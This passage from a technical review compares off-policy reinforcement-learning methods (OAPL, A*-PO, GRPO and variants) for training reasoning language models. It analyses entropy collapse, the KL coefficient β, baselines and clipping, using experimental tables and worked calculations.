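Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, on problems from DeepScaleR, which Sakhi and colleagues also used. They set β to 0.001 and the value temperature to 1. The model wrote eight responses of up to 16,384 tokens to each problem, and the sampler received new model weights every 50 updates. They compared this with GRPO, with extra weights to correct for differences between the generation and training software. The GRPO run used data that was at most one update old.

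Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. OAPL also reached higher accuracy on three sets of contest problems from 2025 (AIME, HMMT and BRUMO), averaged over three runs. The headline scores use each run's best result, which could hide a late decline, but Ritter and colleagues describe OAPL's full training curves as steadier than GRPO's. OAPL also kept learning stably in a further experiment with 100 updates between synchronisations, though they show only accuracy for that experiment, not entropy.

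Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, provides a second check on diversity and was measured for k up to 256. OAPL beat GRPO on average and on every contest except BRUMO, where both methods were above 90 percent at k = 64. Both trained models beat the original model across a wide range of k, and on the November HMMT problems OAPL's lead over the original grew with k. These figures come from the checkpoint with the best single-attempt accuracy, so diversity could still have fallen later in training.

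Ritter and colleagues chose their settings from a small search on mathematics, trying β = 0.01 and 0.001, each with value temperatures of 1 and 5. The best average performance came from β = 0.001 with a value temperature of 1. They give no scores or entropy curves for the other three combinations. Still, the best setting used the weaker regularisation, the opposite of the result for coupled OAPL in the β sweep.

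The search favoured a value temperature of 1 over 5. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, the baseline exceeds the mean reward by 0.11 at a value temperature of 1 and by 0.02 at 5. This excess is the average downward push on the sampled responses right after a synchronisation. If every such push did harm, 5 should have performed better, so either a push of 0.11 is tolerable or the search was too noisy to detect the harm. At the coupled value of 0.001, which the search did not include, the push would be 0.75.

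### OAPL on code

For code, Ritter and colleagues tried to match DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified version of GRPO. They started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and trained in two rounds:

1. The model wrote eight responses to every prompt in DeepCoder's training set. Ritter and colleagues dropped the prompts with no correct response and trained once through the rest, which took about 400 updates.
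2. The updated model wrote new responses to 4,000 randomly chosen prompts, and training went through these four times.

The second round may have had an even longer lag than the first. Four passes over 4,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt and 256 responses per update, take 500 updates if no prompts were dropped.

The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every k tested on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. It needed about 200,000 sampled responses, while DeepCoder needed about 650,000. DeepCoder's early responses had a shorter length limit, and counting each of those as half a response lowers its total to about 580,000.

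Two details favour OAPL in this comparison. Ritter and colleagues report the best of four checkpoints from the second round, and they compare OAPL with their own lower measurement of DeepCoder's accuracy because they could not reproduce the published 60.6 percent. These details matter more for the claim that OAPL equals DeepCoder than for stability. Training at β = 0.001 with a lag of several hundred updates clearly did not ruin the model. They report entropy only for mathematics, so it is unknown whether the model's entropy fell here.

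### A*-PO and its distance from the base model

Brantley and colleagues used β = 0.001 and a value temperature of 1/2 in all their main experiments. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a context limit of 1,024 tokens. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and the KL divergence from the base model.

| Model size | Base accuracy | A*-PO accuracy | GRPO accuracy | A*-PO KL | GRPO KL |
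|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.8% | 57.8% | 58.0% | 0.069 | 0.091 |
| 3B | 50.8% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 0.082 | 0.102 |
| 7B | 62.8% | 76.2% | 73.2% | 0.078 | 0.172 |

A*-PO also had a smaller KL divergence from the base model than the other two methods tested, PPO and REBEL. Brantley and colleagues credit the fixed reference for keeping A*-PO closest to the base model despite its weak penalty. A*-PO does not reset the reference periodically as OAPL does, so the penalty keeps growing as the model moves away. GRPO also made twice as many updates, which may explain part of its larger divergence.

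A small KL divergence is indirect evidence against collapse, because a model that always writes the same text has usually moved far from its base, unless the base already strongly favoured that text. An experiment with longer contexts adds some support. Brantley and colleagues used A*-PO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 16,384 tokens, then tested it on four sets of contest problems. Average accuracy rose from 15.2 to 21.6 percent, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 42.5 to 50.8 percent. PPO reached nearly the same average accuracy but solved 55.0 percent of problems in 32 attempts, so A*-PO was not the best at keeping solutions varied.

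Their theory gives no reason to expect a sudden failure at small β either. The bound on the gap between the learned policy's reward and the optimal policy's contains terms that grow like 1/√β, so the guarantee weakens gradually as β shrinks. With everything else fixed, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.001 makes those terms ten times larger.

The A*-PO results are weak evidence about training on stale data, because the method trains on fresh responses. They show that a squared loss with β = 0.001 can train well on-policy, but not whether it still does when the responses are 32 or 256 updates old.

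### Kimi and KARL

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K1.5 and K2 with a closely related loss, and both would be important examples if their regularisation were known to be weak. Xu and colleagues, who analyse that loss, remark that small regularisation is typical in practice, but the remark does not give a value for Kimi. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) says that the model went through pre-training without a loss spike, and credits this to a new optimiser. That result is not evidence of stability at small β, because pre-training comes before reinforcement learning and has no β.

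The Kimi models suggest that regression on log-ratios with a mean-reward baseline can work at very large scale. Without knowing the coefficient's value, though, we cannot count their training runs as stable runs at small β.

*KARL* reports that OAPL trained GLM 4.5 Air, a large mixture-of-experts model, stably and without the extra corrections that GRPO often needs at that size. On one search task, the score rose from 66.0 to 85.0 over three rounds. The trained model's best score in two attempts also exceeded the original model's best in sixteen, so it had not just narrowed onto answers that the original already gave often. *KARL* uses separate coefficients for the baseline and the penalty, but its description of the loss does not give their values.

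### How the stable runs differ from the β sweep

OAPL's results show that β = 0.001 is not enough to cause collapse, even with long lags. They do not contradict the β sweep, however, because Ritter and colleagues never trained the coupled version. The experiments also differ in almost every other setting:

| | Coupled β sweep | OAPL, mathematics | OAPL, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
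| Smallest β | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Value temperature | equal to β | 1 | 1 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Maximum response length (tokens) | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,000 |
| Updates between synchronisations | 32 | 50 or 100 | 418 |
| Batch size (responses) | 16, unless accumulated | 128, two batches per update | 256 |
| Gradient-norm limit | not stated | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Entropy at the smallest β | collapsed | did not collapse | not reported |

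OAPL was more stable even though its lags were longer than the one in the β sweep. Longer lags generally make training harder, so the difference in lag cannot explain its stability.

Longer responses can strengthen the penalty at a given β, because β multiplies the log-ratio of the whole response. Suppose the log-probability of every token in a wrong answer has fallen by 0.01 nats since the last synchronisation. Over 4,096 tokens this adds up to 41 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty cancels about 4 percent of the coupled baseline's push against that answer. Over 16,384 tokens it adds up to 164 nats. If the value temperature is then set to 1 and a quarter of the group is correct, the baseline's push is smaller, and the penalty cancels about 46 percent of it.

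The same β constrained the model about eleven times more strongly per token in OAPL's mathematics runs than in Sakhi and colleagues' runs, at least for answers that reached the length limit. The longer responses account for a factor of 4 and the lower baseline for a factor of 2.8. A β of 0.001 may therefore have been a less extreme choice for Ritter and colleagues than for Sakhi and colleagues.

Larger groups make the coupled loss's baseline less noisy and, in the theory of Sakhi and colleagues, bring its target closer to the exponential one. But they also make a group more likely to contain a correct answer, which raises the baseline to nearly 1. For a prompt with a 25 percent success rate, going from four responses to eight increases the average downward push at β = 0.001 from 0.43 to 0.65. Using eight responses might therefore not have stabilised the coupled runs.

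A more capable model could have helped these runs stay stable. At a success rate of 75 percent, the same push is only 0.25, because there are fewer wrong answers to suppress. Qwen3-4B-Thinking could use four times as many tokens to finish its reasoning as Qwen3-8B, which was limited to 4,096, so it may well have solved more of its training problems. Neither team reports the success rate on the training prompts.

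Bigger batches probably helped too. If 5 percent of the model's attempts are correct, the chance that a batch contains no correct answer is 44 percent with 16 responses and less than 0.2 percent with 128.

The limit on the gradient norm is a less convincing explanation. The gradient of the squared loss carries a factor of 2β, which is 0.002 here, so if the code follows the published formula, the limit of 0.001 is equivalent to about 0.5 for an ordinary policy gradient. Ritter and colleagues applied the same limit to GRPO, and its entropy still collapsed, while OAPL learned well on code with a limit a thousand times higher. A tight limit might still have delayed the collapse of a coupled run, but nobody has tried it.

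### Two explanations for the steady entropy

Ritter and colleagues attribute OAPL's steady entropy to infrequent synchronisation and to the KL term that keeps the trained model close to the sampler. This is plausible because each synchronisation lets the policy sharpen further, and OAPL synchronises only once every 50 updates, whereas GRPO refreshes its data almost continuously. With responses as long as 16,384 tokens, the KL penalty can also be strong enough to matter despite the small β.

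Rare synchronisation and a KL term may be necessary for steady entropy at small β, but they are evidently not sufficient, because the coupled runs had both and still failed. Those runs used the same form of penalty as the stable runs and synchronised every 32 updates. In the lag sweep, coupled OAPL remained unstable with 128 and 256 updates between synchronisations.

Sakhi and colleagues point instead to the baseline. A value temperature of 1 puts the baseline much closer to the group's mean reward, which removes most of the downward push on the sampled responses. Cao and colleagues' analysis also supports a lower baseline when the data comes from an older policy. The baseline explanation fits both the stable and the unstable runs, but it has not been tested directly. In their search, Ritter and colleagues varied the value temperature alone on stale data, but they compared only 1 and 5, both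 far above the coupled value.

The comparison with GRPO is inconclusive because GRPO also uses a different loss, clips its density ratios and normalises by response length. Any of these could have contributed to its collapse.

The most direct test would repeat OAPL's mathematics experiment with the value temperature lowered from 1 to 0.001 and everything else unchanged. Entropy should collapse or become erratic if the baseline is what keeps it steady, and remain steady if the penalty and the synchronisation interval are responsible. A steady result would make the model, the response length or the batch size a more likely explanation, and the next step would be to rerun the β sweep with a value temperature of 1.

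A second test could keep the value temperature at 1 and synchronise after every update instead of every 50. Entropy should then fall faster if Ritter and colleagues' explanation is right, but not if the baseline explanation is right, because the baseline has little effect on the average update when the data is fresh.

The log-ratios of correct responses could signal a collapse earlier than entropy does. If the downward push causes the collapse, correct responses in a coupled run should start to become less likely soon after a synchronisation, even though their advantages are positive. Both teams already compute these log-ratios for the loss, so recording them would take almost no extra work.

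## What measurements of entropy in other off-policy methods show

The only entropy data from the OAPL experiments are curves from a handful of runs. Teams that train with GRPO and its variants have measured entropy far more often, sometimes while changing one setting at a time. Their losses differ from OAPL's, but all these models compute next-token probabilities with a softmax, so the same arithmetic applies to their entropy.

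### How one update changes entropy

A softmax makes each token's probability p(a) proportional to the exponential of its logit z(a). Differentiating the entropy H with respect to one logit gives

∂H/∂z(a) = −p(a) ( log p(a) + H )

Since H is minus the average of log p, the bracket measures how far the token's log-probability lies above the average. Raising the logit of a token that the model already favours therefore lowers entropy. For a small change Δz(a) in every logit, the effects add up to

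ΔH ≈ −Cov( log p(a), Δz(a) )

where the covariance is taken over tokens sampled from p. This is the covariance rule. Moving towards the exponential target changes each logit in proportion to the advantage, so Δz = ηA for some step size η. An ordinary policy gradient gives Δz = ηpA when the advantages average zero, because the model samples likely tokens more often. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, use this second form.

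In a hypothetical example, a policy chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.898 nats. Only one token leads to a correct answer, and that token's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward.

| Correct token | ΔH when Δz = ηA | ΔH when Δz = ηpA |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% token | −0.232η | −0.081η |
| The 30% token | +0.092η | +0.057η |
| The 10% token | +0.140η | +0.024η |

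For the 60 percent token and η = 0.1, the predicted fall in the first column is 0.023 nats, and the exact fall is 0.024. If the 10 percent token is correct, entropy rises at first, then falls once that token has become the most likely. Under the policy gradient, this early rise is less than a third of the fall in the first row, because the model samples the rare token only 10 percent of the time.

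A single sample's effect on entropy depends on how likely the token was. Rewarding the 60 percent token with an advantage of 1 lowers entropy by 0.134η, while rewarding the 10 percent token raises it by 0.238η. Penalising either token has the opposite effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* that when the sampled token's probability exceeds a threshold, entropy moves in the opposite direction to the advantage, and greater confidence makes the change larger.

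They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base and found that sampled responses were above the equivalent threshold on average. The model was consistently more confident in responses with positive advantages than in the others. That would explain why GRPO loses entropy even though its advantages average zero. Their analysis leaves out clipping and density ratios, so it describes training on fresh data better than training on stale data.

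### Clipping in GRPO

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this value as its advantage, which GRPO multiplies by the token's density ratio. The gradient for a token with a positive advantage usually stops once its ratio passes 1.2, and for a token with a negative advantage once its ratio drops below 0.8. If a token starts with a probability of 10 percent, its own reward therefore stops increasing that probability after it reaches 12 percent. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that the probabilities of rare correct tokens can increase further.

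OAPL uses a penalty instead of clipping. With the coupled baseline at β = 0.001, the penalty stops training from further lowering the probability of a 4,096-token wrong answer once its tokens have lost an average of about 0.24 nats of log-probability, a probability ratio of 0.79. That ratio is close to GRPO's lower clipping limit, but GRPO applies its limit to each token, whereas OAPL restrains only the total. Under OAPL, 100 tokens could lose 10 nats each while the rest stayed unchanged.

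### More updates on the same responses

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. Each batch had 16 responses to each of 256 prompts. They split each batch into one, two or four parts and updated the model once per part, so the later updates used responses from a slightly older version of the model. They also changed the clipping limits, controlled entropy directly, and removed either the positive or the negative advantages. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems.

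| Variant | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper clipping limit of 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
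| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

More updates per batch lowered entropy and slightly raised accuracy, but the model solved fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each. Staleness may not be the only reason, since making four updates per batch also quadruples the updates on the same number of responses. With the higher clipping limit, entropy rose during training, and extra updates made it rise faster. Repeated updates therefore seem to amplify whichever entropy trend the loss already produces.

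Final entropy also depended on the variety of the prompts. When Jin and colleagues trained on 616 similar prompts, it was 0.024, compared with 0.029 for 616 randomly selected prompts and 0.118 for the full set. Despite the lower entropy, accuracy with the similar prompts was 45.1 percent, slightly higher than with the full set.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, tested staleness more directly by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO on data of different ages. On-policy training stayed stable. With older data, entropy fell faster, GRPO clipped more tokens, and training became unstable and could collapse suddenly. They report these results as curves, without final values.

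*BAPO* traces part of the instability to wrong answers. Early in training, the model gets most problems wrong, and its responses to hard problems are longer, so tokens with negative advantages dominate the loss. The method adjusts both clipping limits at each update until tokens with positive advantages contribute about 40 percent of the loss. It outperformed both GRPO and a fixed higher clipping limit across several levels of staleness. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 83.5 percent accuracy on two years of the AIME with *BAPO*, compared with 81.7 percent with GRPO.

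A similar calculation for OAPL separates the stable settings from the unstable ones. When one of the four answers in a group is correct and β = 0.001, the correct answer accounts for 0.05 percent of the total absolute advantage under the coupled baseline, 37 percent when the value temperature is 1, and 50 percent under the shifted mean. This supports the view that coupled OAPL fails partly because it learns almost entirely from wrong answers.

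### Why suppressing wrong answers can lower entropy

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict that view. Entropy was lowest when training excluded negative advantages and highest when it excluded positive ones, and Jin and colleagues conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. If so, a baseline that gives nearly every response a negative advantage should raise entropy.

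In their own clipping experiments, however, lowering the lower limit to 0.72 reduced final entropy from 0.018 to 0.016, while raising it to 0.88 increased final entropy to 0.047. Xi and colleagues likewise found that loosening the lower limit hurt performance and made entropy collapse faster. A looser limit lets the loss keep pushing down tokens that have already become less likely. Penalising a token spreads probability out if the token is likely but concentrates it further if the token is unlikely.

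GRPO limits updates that lower the probability of unlikely tokens in two ways that OAPL does not. Its density ratio shrinks these updates as a token's probability falls, and clipping then stops them. In OAPL, only the β penalty weakens the updates against a wrong answer, so at small β they can continue long after the answer has become rare.

The covariance rule predicts how the drift on stale data described earlier affects entropy. In that drift, a uniform downward push c changes each logit in proportion to c(π(a) − π_old(a)). Suppose the old policy had probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the current policy has sharpened to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, the covariance between log π and the logit changes is 0.046c, so entropy keeps falling. If it has flattened to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, the covariance is −0.023c, so entropy keeps rising.

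Lowering the probability of stale samples can therefore reinforce either a rise or a fall in entropy, which fits the mixed entropy curves in the lag sweep. This also explains how negative advantages could raise entropy in a clipped GRPO run but contribute to its collapse in OAPL.

### Rounding errors and entropy control

Rounding in training software can also change entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but low precision. Between 4 and 8, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.03 apart. GRPO calculates a probability ratio by taking the exponential of the difference between two rounded log-probabilities. Because the exponential is convex, rounding errors make this ratio too high on average.

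Rewarded tokens therefore reach the upper clipping limit too early, and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late. Both errors reduce entropy. When Petrenko and colleagues computed the ratios more precisely and trained in float16, which has finer steps, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld, a set of tool-use tasks, rose instead of collapsing.

This bias should not affect OAPL, which neither exponentiates nor clips its log-ratios. At β = 0.001, an error of one nat in a response's log-ratio would change the quantity inside OAPL's squared loss by only 0.001. Less precise gradients could still matter, but nobody has repeated the β sweep at a different precision.

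Petrenko and colleagues also compared GRPO with RLOO, which they ran strictly on-policy. GRPO lost nearly 90 percent of its entropy, and RLOO lost considerably less. They prove that if every ratio stays within GRPO's usual limits, entropy at any position can fall by at most 20 percent per round, but ten such falls would remove 89 percent of the entropy there.

They propose two ways to hold entropy near its starting level:

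- REPO subtracts a multiple of each token's log-probability, relative to the average, from its advantage. It doubles or halves the multiple depending on whether entropy is too low or too high.
- ADAPO moves DAPO's upper clipping limit between 1.20 and 1.32 in steps of 5 percent of its distance from 1.

Models trained with either method scored higher than those trained with GRPO or DAPO. OAPL's penalty resembles REPO's, since it subtracts β log(π/π_old) from the advantage. But it penalises sharpening only relative to the old policy, and each synchronisation replaces that policy with the current one, so earlier sharpening is no longer penalised.

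### How sampling noise lowers entropy

The covariance rule predicts no change in entropy on average when every response gets the same reward and the samples are fresh. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that entropy can still fall, through what they call variance accumulation. In their simplest case, the model repeatedly samples responses and trains on them with a reward of 1, whether or not they are correct. The average parameter change is zero, but each update still changes the parameters.

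The theorem assumes that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. By Jensen's inequality, the expected entropy after an update is then at most the entropy before it, and strictly lower if the updates vary. These losses can accumulate over repeated updates.

The three-token policy makes this concrete. With a step size of 0.5, the exact changes in entropy are:

| Sampled token | Chance | Change with reward +1 | Change with reward −1 |
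|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% token | 60% | −0.078 | +0.054 |
| The 30% token | 30% | +0.049 | −0.125 |
| The 10% token | 10% | +0.115 | −0.113 |
| Average | | −0.021 | −0.016 |

When training penalises every sample, most steps raise entropy because likely tokens are sampled, and so penalised, most often. Entropy falls less often, but by larger amounts. Huang and colleagues gave a language model a reward of −1 for every response and saw the predicted pattern of rare but pronounced drops in entropy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they found that methods that reduce noise in the advantages also reduced the loss of entropy, while the final training reward was similar.

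The theorem applies only where entropy is concave in the logits. With two tokens, this holds only while neither has more than about 82 percent of the probability. Beyond that point, small random updates raise entropy on average. Language models are more certain than this at many positions, so the theorem better explains an early decline in entropy than a collapse to near zero.

In the β sweep, each update probably used only 16 responses, so sampling noise may have contributed to the collapse. But the shifted mean stayed stable at the same batch size, so small batches alone cannot have caused it.

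### A KL penalty to the initial model

*ReToolSQL* tests a KL coefficient's effect on entropy most directly. With a decaying KL penalty, the smaller model's final entropy was 0.20, compared with 0.10 without a penalty. Accuracy was also 2.09 percent higher with the penalty when the model answered once, and 1.96 percent higher when it answered by majority vote over 16 attempts.

The penalty coefficient in *ReToolSQL* plays a different role from OAPL's β. It scales a penalty for divergence from the frozen initial model and does not affect the baseline, whereas lowering β in coupled OAPL also raises the baseline. The *ReToolSQL* result therefore shows that a weak penalty can slow entropy loss, but it does not establish a safe value of β for OAPL.

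### When entropy rises too far

Preventing collapse can cause the opposite problem, entropy explosion, in which the model's output becomes so random that learning stalls. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and saw entropy rise sharply between steps 10 and 80, then stay high and volatile after step 100 while accuracy levelled off. Most of the increase came from responses with negative advantages. The tokens at high-entropy positions also became more uniform, with "so" and "let" replacing words such as "wait" and "perhaps", so the high entropy did not reflect useful exploration.

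Wu and colleagues used a quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline instead of the group mean. With right-or-wrong rewards and their threshold at 60 percent, the baseline is 0 on prompts that the model solves at most 60 percent of the time and 1 on easier prompts. The model therefore learns only from correct answers on hard prompts and only from wrong answers on easy ones. This steadied entropy and improved single-attempt accuracy. Coupled OAPL at small β has a baseline near 1 for every group with at least one correct answer, so in those groups the model learns almost only from wrong answers, even on hard prompts.

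The proof that a higher baseline raises entropy is less convincing than the experiment. In the proof, a constant baseline can change the average update even on fresh data, where its contribution to the exact gradient is zero. On stale data a constant baseline can change the average update, but its effect on entropy depends on how the policy has changed since the data was generated.

Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, discards responses with positive advantages when entropy is too low and responses with negative advantages when it is too high. In their experiments, holding entropy near 0.5 worked for about 200,000 training samples. After that, the model answered so many questions correctly that few wrong answers remained to raise entropy, and entropy began to fluctuate sharply. Steadily lowering the target from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 worked better, so a gradual fall to low entropy can be compatible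 with good training.

### Does losing entropy make reward fall?

Cui and colleagues (2025) observed an approximately linear relationship between entropy and accuracy during training. This suggests that gains in accuracy use up entropy, and that a model stops improving when little entropy is left.

Jin and colleagues found a much less regular relationship between entropy and average accuracy. They computed rank correlations, where 1 means that the two always rise together and −1 that one always falls as the other rises. The correlation was 0.42 on AIME 2024 but between −0.15 and 0.09 on the other four mathematics sets. It was −0.89 on a programming benchmark and 0.63 on an instruction-following test. Across their 19 main training variants, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.884, while average accuracy on mathematics stayed between 42.2 and 45.7 percent.

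Entropy correlated somewhat better with the range of problems that a model could solve. Its correlation with the share solved at least once in 64 attempts was positive on all five mathematics sets, ranging from 0.13 to 0.59. The larger *ReToolSQL* model was an exception. Its entropy ended below 0.1, yet the share of questions it solved within 16 attempts barely changed, from 76.9 percent before reinforcement learning to 77.2 percent after.

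Part of the relationship can run from accuracy to entropy. Huang and colleagues split whole-response entropy into three parts:

H = h(s) + s H₊ + (1 − s) H₋

Here s is the success rate, H₊ and H₋ are the entropies among correct and wrong responses, and h(s) is at most 0.69 nats. In their experiments, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If H₊ stays at 300 nats and H₋ at 900, raising the success rate from 25 to 75 percent lowers total entropy from about 750 to 450 nats, even though the correct responses remain as varied as before.

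Experiments that control entropy provide better evidence about cause. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting value by adding an entropy bonus whenever it fell too low. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving after the ordinary run had levelled off, but the average over all five mathematics sets was only 0.4 points higher. In Li and colleagues' long runs, GRPO's score on MATH500 rose from 75.2 after 100,000 samples to 76.6 after 400,000, while Entrocraft's rose from 76.9 to 79.9. Entrocraft also changes which responses the model learns from, so the gain may not come from entropy alone.

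Losing entropy early in training may harm a model's performance later. Petrenko and colleagues found that the total entropy a model maintained over training predicted its accuracy better than its final entropy did. They also took models trained on AppWorld or mathematics and trained them on the other task. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned much less in the second stage than those trained with REPO.

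Losing entropy can therefore limit further learning, but this does not fully explain the results of the β sweep. Coupled OAPL's accuracy fell as its entropy collapsed, so rising accuracy cannot have caused the fall in entropy. Low entropy is also not enough to explain the poor accuracy, since GRPO models with entropies near 0.02 kept their accuracy. In the lag sweep, reward also worsened when entropy rose. More likely, the same faulty updates reduced both entropy and accuracy. If so, an entropy bonus could keep coupled OAPL's output varied without restoring its accuracy, whereas a lower baseline should improve both.
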